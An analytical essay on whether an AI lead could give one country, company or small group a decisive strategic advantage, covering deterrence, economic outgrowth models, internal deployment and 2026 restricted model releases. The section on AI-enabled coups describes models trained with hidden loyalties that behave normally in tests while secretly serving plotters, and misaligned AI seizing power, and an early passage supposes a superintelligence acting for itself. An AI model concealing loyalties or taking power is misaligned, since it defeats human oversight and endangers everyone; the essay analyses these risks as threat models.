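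An AI acting for itself might accept losses that no government would. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* pointed out that an AI could restore its destroyed copies from backups, so it might accept losing 99% of its side if it destroyed all of the enemy's. The author agreed that an attacker like that needs a much smaller lead. Nuclear weapons may therefore fail to deter a superintelligence acting for itself, even if they would deter a government that has one.

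Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could win a war depends mostly on timing. Winter-Levy compares how fast a country can turn AI into a military advantage with how fast the threatened country can adapt. Filling the sea with drones or space with interceptors would take years, and the rival would see it happening. New software that finds missile launchers in data the United States already has could work almost at once, and the rival might never know. The claim is therefore most plausible for tracking launchers and for hacking, and least plausible for missile defence. Finding submarines is the main obstacle, because it would probably require a lot of new equipment.

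The fear of such an attack could be dangerous even if the attack would fail. A country that doubted its ability to retaliate might let more officers launch weapons or automate the decision. Either change would make an accidental war more likely. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and if it doesn't, everyone is in danger whoever wins. Even if deterrence survives, they think the leader could win wars in places that its rivals would not risk nuclear war to defend. If the United States fell behind, for example, it might lose its influence over the South China Sea while remaining safe at home.

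### From inventions to military power

Even a real breakthrough has to spread through an army before it wins a war. Ding and Dafoe's work suggests this is slow because technologies like electricity strengthen armed forces through many separate improvements across the economy. Fearon argues that if an AI designed a brilliant drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of production details and then work out how soldiers should use it. Their different interests and incomplete information would add to the delay at each stage.

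Aschenbrenner expects robots to take over the physical work, and armies of robots would not need years of retraining. But people would have to build the first robot factories. The history of electricity is therefore most relevant to the early months of a lead, when the leader is supposed to win.

### Whether the race has a finish line

Arbel and Tokson argue that the race offers nothing to win, because weapons have always spread to other countries with the means to build them, and AI spreads faster. When OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, it revealed little about its methods. But the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too. Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft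 and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down.

Arbel and Tokson allow one exception. A country could win for good if it used a temporary lead to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. A decisive strategic advantage would make this possible, so their objection doesn't rule one out. But it does imply that winning would have to mean subduing the rival in one of these ways, and Arbel and Tokson reasonably ask politicians who promise to win to say whether they mean a war of domination.

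Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, is sceptical for a similar reason. Sam Roggeveen's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, published by the Lowy Institute, quotes his view that Chinese companies would soon follow American ones to superintelligence, so an advantage would have to be "decisive immediately". Roggeveen adds that the importance of being first depends on the conflict. Getting the atomic bomb first mattered enormously during the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second mattered much in the Cold War.

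### A lead without a theory of victory

Many analysts complain that those in the AI race rarely explain how a better AI would bring victory. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, Andrew Lohn's September 2026 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out the missing steps. A country has to develop AI, deploy it, gain a specific advantage over a competitor and then turn that advantage into something it wants, despite the competitor's efforts to stop it. Lohn calls a plan for the last step a theory of victory. He describes six kinds, including dominance, in which the stronger side imposes its will; denial, which stops an opponent from reaching its goals, for instance by withholding chips; and cooperation, which seeks gains both sides can share. Lohn thinks the United States has relied mainly on dominance.

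He expects AI to provide only a limited number of decisive advantages, because of bottlenecks, countermeasures and leads that may be too small or too brief. Aschenbrenner has a theory of victory, in which the winner first achieves dominance and then gets cooperation on its own terms. Dominance is the weakest part of the theory, because he describes several weapons but then says that the more important ones will be inventions nobody can yet imagine.

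Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go along. If the defender disconnects its command systems, the AI supposedly brainwashes the officers. If the defender smuggles in bombs, the AI supposedly finds them all. Fearon tries to set some limits. For example, an AI cannot break the laws of physics, and it cannot predict where an attack will come from if a general decides by tossing a coin in private. These limits mean that an AI could not be certain of success, but it might still succeed. Physicists in 1900 could not have described the atomic bomb, so our inability to name a decisive weapon now is only weak evidence that none will ever exist.

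People who take superintelligence very seriously have noticed the same gap. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) analyses a national project, based on the proposals of Aschenbrenner and Amodei, in which the United States races to superintelligence and takes control of AI worldwide. Barnett and Scher say that earlier accounts of such scenarios are often vague. They list turning better AI into a decisive advantage as one of the project's challenges, alongside staying ahead and avoiding war. How the project might achieve that advantage at all is one of their roughly 400 open research questions, and they do not name a weapon, a kind of cyberattack or any other capability that would be enough.

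## Could the leading country outgrow the rest of the world

A country might be able to dominate the world without attacking anyone if its economy grew far larger than all the others combined. Tom Davidson examines this route to a DSA in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. He concludes that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop diffusion, the spread of its technology to other countries by copying, trade, publication or theft.

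### Why the larger economy would pull ahead

In recent history, economies have doubled roughly every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and it still would be after a century of equal growth.

Davidson thinks AGI could end this pattern once AI and robots can do physical as well as mental work. Today a country can spend its income on more machines, but it can't quickly produce more workers. With AGI it could, and the extra workers would produce more income to spend on still more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with an equation:

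Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is the time in years, and k sets the pace. The growth rate is k times the economy's current size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose k is 0.01 and two economies start at sizes 2 and 1. The larger one grows at 2% a year at first and the smaller one at 1%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
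|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, so it must stop holding before then. Davidson's argument needs only a period in which output doubles every couple of years. A country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If it is still 14 years ahead when both economies double every two years, it is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. Kokotajlo's example of two cars on the motorway works the same way, and Davidson's argument shares its weakness, because both assume that the follower depends entirely on its own progress.

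Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much, as Davidson acknowledges. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, examines whether AI could separate rich and poor countries as the Industrial Revolution did. The estimates it collects range from a 1% to a 45% increase in output, mostly over ten years. If AI raised American output by 45% and no other country's, the US share of world output would rise from 25% to only about 33%.

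Those estimates assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. The council also cites a 2001 calculation by Robin Hanson in which machines can do every job and the economy grows by 45% a year, but leaves AGI out of its own analysis. Davidson's argument therefore depends on nearly complete automation, which requires robots as much as software.

### Trade and the 50% threshold

The equation treats each country as if it grew in isolation. Countries that trade share much of what makes them grow, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. If the United States, with 25% of world output, stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading with each other, they would together form the larger economy and would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

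Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take the United States past that threshold. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from 1% to 8%. The American share is already 25%, so it can't grow eightfold, and Davidson instead multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight. That ratio is now 1 to 3, and a ratio of 8 to 3 would give the United States a little over 70% of world output. The same calculation would take China from 20% to two-thirds.

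The comparison is loose. Britain's rise took four centuries, and at the end of them it still had only 8%.

A bloc could reach the threshold more easily. On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce about 50.5% of world output. The bloc would lose that majority if Canada left.

### Whether the leader could do without the others

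No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on many other specialised suppliers around the world. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what those companies know.

Davidson imagines a break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its economy grew more slowly for a while but never shrank. If economies were doubling every year or faster, the loss might not last long. The threat of cutting off trade might be enough to win the country terms of trade that protected its lead.

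The conclusion depends on the damage being about equal. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and its economy shrinks to a third of its size, while the rest of the world's economy shrinks only by half. Each side then has 20% of the old total, so the leader no longer has a majority. An essential supplier like ASML could also demand a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and deal with whoever was second in AI.

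### Whether other countries would catch up

Davidson considers diffusion the most serious objection. Countries behind the frontier can copy technologies that the leading country has to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly for this reason. The Council of Economic Advisers describes the last 25 years as a great convergence, in which many developing countries grew faster than the richest ones.

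The leading country would have to control what its companies sell, as well as protect its secrets from spies and hackers. Buyers can take apart a chip, a phone or a robot to see how it works, and they can distil an AI model by training their own model on its outputs. The seller profits from each sale and has no reason to care that the buyer's country learns from it. The government would therefore have to forbid many profitable deals, which would make the country poorer in the short run in exchange for a larger share of the world economy later.

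The leading country would be most tempted to sell AI labour to other countries just after AGI arrived, when it would have an enormous supply of mental labour but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers would be abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to make advanced robots with the machines they already have. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany too. American companies might still collect most of the profit, especially if only one of them had the best AI. If several were competing for German customers, much of the profit could stay in Germany.

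How fast other countries could copy the leader's technology depends on the AI available to them. Suppose the leader progresses at 100 times the normal pace, and engineers elsewhere, working without advanced AI, need a year to copy one of its robots. By then the leader has made a century of ordinary progress, and the copy is obsolete. But if those engineers can rent the leader's AI, or have one nearly as good, they can work much faster. The leader would therefore protect its lead more by keeping its best AI at home than by refusing to export its robots.

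Davidson doubts that the United States would try to outgrow everyone, since its companies compete with each other and many Americans would object to impoverishing friendly democracies. A small group that had seized power might try. Davidson thinks it most likely that the United States and its allies would try to outgrow authoritarian countries, perhaps by extending today's export controls on AI chips.

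Some American policies in 2026 would spread technology abroad, while others could help a group of countries keep it to themselves. The Council of Economic Advisers wrote that the Trump administration was establishing global dominance "through technology exports", which would bring in money but also spread the technology. The Council also praised Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar. A partnership like this could become the kind of bloc Davidson describes if its members agreed to keep their best technology from everyone else.

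### Whether the winners would stay together

Success would set a dangerous precedent, because a majority of the winners could later do the same to the minority, as among Bostrom's conspirators. People who foresee this may prefer not to start.

Davidson suggests that a bloc might take the risk anyway, or use AI to make promises its members could not break. He finds two other replies more convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy could unite the bloc against outsiders without giving any part of it a reason to exclude the rest. And if the winner is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

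The reply about government applies only to a single country, which would have to more than double its current share to reach the threshold. The American-led bloc has already reached it, but has no government to hold it together and would have to rely on ideology or promises.

### Whether economic size is enough

Davidson deliberately leaves out war, which is a large omission. Outgrowing the world would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage only if it eventually used its wealth and technology to overcome its rivals' second-strike capability. Those rivals could see the leader's share of world output rising for years beforehand and might attack while they still had a chance.

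### Resources in space

The leading country could also grow by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured the rest could in principle produce far more than the whole world does now.

Taking space resources would increase the leader's share only if it got more of space than it already had of the world economy. If a country with 60% of world output took 60% of the solar system, its share would stay at 60%. But Davidson points out that taking space resources could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country is far ahead in technology and has 90% of world output. Once it reaches the limits of what technology can do, the others will catch up. If it has taken 90% of the solar system by then, the others will still have only a tenth of the resources even after they match its technology.

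*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that a small head start in space could bring much more than a proportional share. Its example is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The first collectors power asteroid mining, which supplies material for more collectors. In the essay's model, the collecting area grows about 80-fold in four years, so a rival that started four years late would have to invest $40 billion to match an original investment of $500 million. American law already lets companies mine asteroids and keep what they find.

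The calculation assumes that rivals would not act for four years. One reader replied that industry able to copy itself in space could presumably do so on Earth too, and that everyone who had it would start at once. Another likened the gap between today's space technology and the self-copying factories the plan requires to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory. Davidson commented that Earth has so much room for growth that one country might gain a DSA before space mattered.

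### Whether a single company could do it

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world and finds it unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its competitors.

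Next, the company would have to turn its advantage in mental labour into factories, robots and other physical capital before a competitor caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital, far more than any company could buy. Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months left. If its capital doubled every month, it would end up with $512 trillion.

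Monthly doubling is a very demanding assumption. Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, and at that pace the company would have less than $2 trillion after nine months. He later added that the relevant AI is the more advanced kind that would follow a software intelligence explosion, which makes faster doubling more plausible. A company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped its rivals, but its own government could see it building enormous industrial power and would have strong reasons to step in.

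### A model with diffusion in it

Davidson's equation has no term for diffusion, so it can't show how much would be enough to hold the leader back. The RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a model that can. It has a leader and a follower, each of which can be a country or a bloc, and it tracks four gaps between them:

- Technology, or how good each side's AI is.
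- Deployment, or how widely each economy uses it.
- Hardware, such as chips, data centres and power supplies.
- Capital, meaning other productive assets such as ordinary factories.

The leader starts with a temporary advantage that lasts from 3 to 24 months and then fades. The gaps that remain shrink until the two sides are level if the system is stable, but if it is unstable they widen one another, and even a small lead keeps growing. Sytsma calls this instability a decisive economic advantage. A country can therefore be far ahead without having this advantage, or have it while only slightly ahead.

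In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. Two equations then decide the outcome:

Yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

Yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

λx and λz describe what each gap would do by itself. They are negative if the follower tends to catch up, and a λx of −0.14 would halve the technology gap in about five years. β is how much the leader improves its AI by using it widely, for example because it collects more data. ρ is how much better AI increases its use. When λx and λz are both negative, the gaps grow if:

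βρ > λxλz

Suppose λx is −0.15 and λz is −0.20, so that the threshold is 0.03. If β is 0.1 and ρ is 0.4, their product is 0.04, which is above the threshold, and the leader pulls away. With a technology gap of 1 and a deployment gap of 1.8, the technology gap loses 0.15 a year to catching up and gains 0.18 from deployment. The deployment gap loses 0.36 and gains 0.40, so both gaps grow. If ρ is only 0.2, the product is 0.02, which is below the threshold. The deployment gap then loses 0.36 but gains only 0.20, and both gaps eventually close.

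Both processes are slow this close to the threshold. In the diverging example, the gaps eventually grow by about 2.7% a year. The model measures gaps in logarithms, so a leader that was 20% ahead would need about 26 years to get 44% ahead. In the converging example, the gaps take about 22 years to halve.

A shortage of hardware changes the condition, because the leader can't use its AI more widely without more chips. It can, however, spend its higher income on them. When investment responds quickly, the gaps then grow if:

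βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Here μ is how strongly extra income increases the leader's hardware advantage, and λh is how the hardware gap would change by itself. With the same λx, a λh of −0.20 and a μ of 0.05, the leader pulls away only if β is above 0.45. The β of 0.1 that was enough before is now much too low, so the leader would not pull away while the chip shortage lasted. With a β of 0.5, the leader would pull away despite the shortage, and its ability to outspend the follower on chips would help keep it ahead.

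λx can also be positive. This is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion, in which better AI helps the leader to improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up. Within the ranges Sytsma uses, the system is then always unstable.

### How often the leader came to dominate

Sytsma ran 4,000 20-year simulations with random values for most of the model's quantities, about 500 for each combination of four lengths of initial lead and two speeds of investment. The table shows how often the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower.

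| Initial lead | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The gaps closed in 20% to 24% of the runs, whatever the length of the lead. In the remaining runs the system was unstable but changed slowly, and on average the leader was only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer lead therefore made extreme dominance more likely but hardly changed how often the system was stable.

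An intelligence explosion occurred in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the loop between technology and deployment drove 2. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. A few of the runs with an explosion took only three years.

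Sytsma then tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A strong denial policy, which restricted the leader's chips and slowed its research, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 12% of the cases with one. Limiting the use of the leader's AI in other countries prevented the gap in at most 19% and 1% of these cases, respectively. Acting earlier helped, and strong denial that began early enough prevented the gap in about a quarter of the cases with an intelligence explosion.

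Sytsma concludes that a weak response early on works better than a strong one later. This fits the cases with an intelligence explosion better than those without one, where tripling the strength of denial at the same fivefold gap raised its success rate from 30% to 93%. These percentages come from only about 80 runs. A real follower may also have no way to deny the leader anything. The United States can restrict China's access to chips because it and its allies control much of the supply, but a country behind in both technology and hardware would rarely have that power.

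### How much the assumed ranges decide

About half the runs end in extreme dominance largely because of the values Sytsma allowed for λx. He drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and a positive value produces an intelligence explosion, so about 62.5% of the runs had one by assumption. A hundredfold gap opened in 78% of those roughly 2,500 runs and in about 5% of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who gave a positive λx only a 10% chance and accepted the rest of the model would expect extreme dominance about 13% of the time.

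The upper limit of 0.50 depends on a guess about diffusion. Sytsma starts from estimates of how much automated research would speed up AI software, and assumes that a quarter of the leader's gain would remain after copying by the follower. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 0.2, and 40% of the runs would have an intelligence explosion. Davidson's main uncertainty therefore remains as one of the model's assumptions.

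Sytsma drew β and ρ from 0 to 1 because nobody has measured either for AGI. In the example with a threshold of 0.03, a random pair from that range has an 86% chance of making the gaps grow. If the range were 0 to 0.2, the chance would be 3%. The choice of range affects the claim that most systems are unstable more than it affects the hundredfold cases, since hardware usually ran short before the loop between technology and deployment could get that far.

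Sytsma deliberately made the ranges wide and warns against treating the results as forecasts. The model is more useful for showing which quantities to measure. For example, if researchers found that widespread use of AI improved the technology only slightly, they could rule out some routes to dominance without knowing when AGI would arrive.

Two simplifications in the model may make lasting dominance look more likely than it is. First, the follower does not copy harder as it falls further behind, although it would have more to gain from doing so. Sytsma notes that if it did, the gap might become very large but would stop growing. Second, the model has no explicit trade in AI services, so it leaves out Davidson's example of German factories, where the leader's own companies help other countries keep up.

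Finally, Sytsma assumes that AGI does what its operators want and stays under human control. This is optimistic for the runs with an intelligence explosion, which produce 96% of the hundredfold gaps. In those runs the leader's AI improves fastest, and its developers have the least time to check each new system before it helps build the next one.

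## Models kept inside the company and power held by a few

In Sytsma's model, the leader is a country or bloc that acts as one. In practice, a few people at an AI company decide who may use its best model, and they can keep it for themselves. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the public can use it too. Every developer does some of this, because staff have to test a model before selling it. It becomes a source of power if the internal model is much better than anything outsiders have and stays that way for months.

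### Why a developer might hold back its best model

A company has a limited number of chips, and chips used to serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. If a model is very good at AI research, its developer may gain more by using it to develop the next model than by selling it. Keeping the model inside the company also protects it from distillation.

Developers may also keep a model inside the company to prevent misuse, because a model that finds security flaws for the people who fix them can also find them for criminals. A government may also want to use a model before anyone else does. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), an American executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary programme in which developers can give the government confidential access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted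 partners get them.

Competition can also push a developer to release a model quickly. If a rival will have an equally good model next month, a company that waits loses the only month in which it could have charged more. Keeping a model internal is therefore easiest for a developer that is clearly ahead.

A company may limit its best model to a few approved users because it fears misuse or because it wants to hoard the model, so outsiders can't infer the motive from the restriction alone. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* offers early access to governments, hospitals and telecommunications services so they can strengthen their defences before new threats arrive. But Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* says the first users include "a trusted group of Google Cloud customers". Early access may well protect these customers, but it also gives organisations a reason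 to buy from Google.

Decisions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence of its motives. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Google and Microsoft access to a model it was withholding from the public, although both develop competing models. In November it said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. That delay restricts Anthropic's own staff, which a company worried only about outsiders would have no reason to do.

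### How AI could replace a coup's supporters

In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB tried to take over the government. They had tanks in Moscow, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and they can check anyone who tries to rule by force by refusing.

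*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper for Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies, and describes three ways this could happen.

The most open way for a leader to concentrate power is to replace people with AI systems loyal to that leader. A president could order the army to adopt autonomous weapons and officials to hand their work to AI, with each system built to obey the president above everyone else. Every step might look like ordinary modernisation. By the time the president gave an illegal order, few of the people who could have refused it would still be in their jobs.

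AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company, or a few engineers, could train a model to behave normally in every test while secretly serving them. If the armed forces then used that model to run drones or command networks, the plotters would have military systems loyal to them without recruiting any soldiers. Today they would have to hide the plot from many researchers. This would be easier in a company where AI does most of the research, because fewer people would understand how each model was trained. A model with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on to the next model it helped build.

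A small group could have exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Suppose a company's internal model is better than any human expert at hacking, persuasion, weapons design and political strategy, and the company can run a million copies of it. A chief executive with private use of those copies would have a larger and more capable staff than any government department, and nobody outside would know what the copies were doing. The group could use money, influence and stolen secrets to gather power for months before doing anything that looked like a coup.

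Governments already know less about the best models than the companies that build them do. American companies invested $109 billion in AI in 2024, while the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on nondefence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. Segal warns that companies with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power.

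The threat could equally come from a government. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that, according to The Next Web, no American company had received before. Segal calls this an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic. Those two uses would make a leader much less dependent on willing police and soldiers, though there is no sign that anyone at the Pentagon was planning a coup. Anthropic's refusal was therefore a check on state power, but it also meant that a private company overruled an elected government about its own army. Segal thinks the dispute left open who should govern AI.

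People who seized power this way might not keep it. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter conceded that a successful coup would suggest that alignment was working, because the AI systems would have handed power to the person who instructed them. But the commenter thought that attempting a coup would make it much easier for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust their AI with the takeover and could hardly use humans to supervise it.

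### Why a coup needs less than a decisive strategic advantage

A group that wants to take over its own country has far less to overcome than one that wants to dominate the world. Nuclear weapons are no use against plotters in the capital. The group doesn't have to defeat the whole army, since in many successful coups a small force took the main command centres while everyone else waited to see who would win. It might need an advantage over the security services for only a few days.

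A successful group would also take over whatever lead its country had. Suppose the leading American company is one month ahead of its closest domestic competitor and nine months ahead of China. A one-month lead is very small against the rest of the world. But if the company's leaders could use it to take control of the US government, they would have a nine-month lead and control the other companies' chips, the armed forces and the nuclear arsenal. They could then try to disarm foreign rivals, or outgrow them without domestic opposition.

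The coup's leaders would still face the submarines and mobile launchers that protect other nuclear powers. They might also lose part of their country's AI lead if engineers resigned or allies stopped supplying chipmaking machines. A group that took over a country well behind in AI would have no prospect of a DSA over other countries, so the danger of such a DSA is greatest in the United States, followed by China.

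Coups in rich, long-established democracies are extremely rare, and American power is spread across courts, states, agencies and several branches of the armed forces. A one-month lead might also give plotters little advantage if the government could buy a nearly equal model from someone else and use it to uncover the plot. Hidden loyalties would get around this defence, because the government's own AI systems would be secretly serving the plotters.

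### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare, according to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

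Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the programme began with nearly 50 members and that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations. The launch partners listed in WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview* are all American and include Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Other countries benefited when these partners fixed widely used software, but had no say in what the partners looked for.

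In April, Anthropic decided who could use this particular model and said it did not plan to make it generally available, though it hoped that users could eventually deploy models of the same class. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, which it described as having similar capabilities, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. It also made Mythos 5, a version without Fable's strict safeguards. Within days, the US government overruled Anthropic and ordered restrictions on Fable. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, the resulting halt in Fable's deployment had reached its seventh day.

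Rivals seem to have taken longer than nine weeks to catch up. On 21 July, fifteen weeks after the Mythos announcement, Google introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised model that it also restricted. Quartz (2026) reported that the model found 55 confirmed vulnerabilities in a widely used piece of browser software, compared with 36 for Claude Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 was an older, publicly available Anthropic model, so this does not show that Google had matched Mythos. Quartz cites CNBC's judgement that the release put Google in a position to narrow Anthropic's lead.

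The monopoly was short, at nine or fifteen weeks, and about 200 organisations shared part of it. Those figures don't include the time before the announcement, when only Anthropic's staff could use the model. That earlier period would be more useful to a group planning a coup, because outsiders might not know that the model existed.

### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a small group of cyber defenders would get the model that week, and other trusted partners would get it gradually through the Fairwind Program. Google also took part in the government's voluntary testing of unreleased models.

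Carbon scored 59 on an AI capabilities index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking* (Levytam, 2026) notes that this put it ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the highest-ranked model in the world was not available to the public. The restriction lasted 13 days, until 10 November, when *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its release to developers, companies, scientists and consumers.

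By 18 November, three weeks after the announcement, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra above every Google model. If Google had kept Carbon to itself for six months, it would have lost sales to better models for most of that time. When several developers are nearly level, this competition limits both secrecy and how long defenders can have a head start. An AI may find and repair a flaw in hours, but hospitals and power companies often take weeks to test and install the repair, so a 13-day head start probably helped only the best-organised of them.

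### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. It did so to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause has no fixed end date and is meant to last until Anthropic has better filters against misuse. Models that were already public stayed available. Anthropic can still give new models to selected partners, as it did with Mythos Preview, because the pause applies only to general release.

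Amodei announced the pause in an essay, along with a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Anthropic had been public for only eleven days, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that its shares rose on the news. Some investors may have taken the announcement as a sign of how good the unreleased models were.

In the first week of December, it was too early to say how quickly rivals would match whatever Anthropic was holding back. In the meantime, the pause keeps dangerous capabilities away from criminals, but each month of research without releases widens the gap between what Anthropic's staff can use and what everyone else can. The 14-day wait slows this a little by delaying the use of each new model in research. A company trying to build a secret lead would choose almost exactly this kind of long pause on release, but with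 no limit on internal use.

### The restricted cryptography findings

Companies can also withhold what a model has discovered. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and chose not to publish their methods or the exact dates.

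The companies say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged everyone to move to those standards faster, citing private disclosures from AI companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that eight large technology companies supported the call, and that the mixed messages made it hard even for security experts to tell how serious the problem was.

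A software flaw can be repaired in days, but replacing cryptography takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to replace theirs, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Most organisations will probably be slower. A few people at two companies and in one government will therefore know more than everyone else, possibly for a long time, about a weakness in systems that much of the world still uses.

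The government also has conflicting interests, because the NSA both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones. An agency that learns of a weakness early has some reason to exploit it abroad before anyone fixes it. The public warning reduces that opportunity, since foreign governments can now upgrade too. The companies say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, so officials may have influenced how soon everyone else found out.

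As far as outsiders can tell, neither company had the discovery to itself for long enough to matter. The companies are withholding the dates, so outsiders cannot calculate how far apart the two discoveries were. But both laboratories made the discovery independently in recent months, which suggests that others with similar models could too. The companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". Restriction in this case allows time to upgrade, and how much depends on how soon a less careful laboratory finds the same thing.

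### Wide release against restriction

OpenAI's founders hoped that many AI systems of similar strength would keep any one bad actor in check. Releasing models helps bring that about. It lets opposition parties, journalists, smaller companies and other countries use the same tools as the people in power, and it shows everyone what AI can now do. But it also gives those tools to people who want to hack hospitals or make biological weapons.

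Giving a handful of organisations access to a dangerous model, rather than just one, may provide much of the protection against concentrated power with only a small part of the risk of misuse that wide access would bring. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing the model or letting it leak, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 0.5% with five organisations, 5% with 50 and 18% with 200. Five institutions might be enough to notice and resist an attempt by one of them to take over, provided they really are independent.

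The harm from misuse depends on the capability. If a model can find software flaws, defenders can use it to repair them, and each repair protects everyone who installs it, so wide release is reasonable after defenders have had a short head start. The case for restriction is much stronger for a model that can design a new disease, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people.

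Releasing a model also equalises power less than it seems to. The public usually gets a model with safeguards, while insiders can use one without them, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Even if a developer published a model's weights, an owner of a million chips could run far more copies than a university. Release also makes a model with a hidden loyalty more dangerous, because it can do the most harm when ministries, banks and armies all depend on it.

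### Proposed remedies

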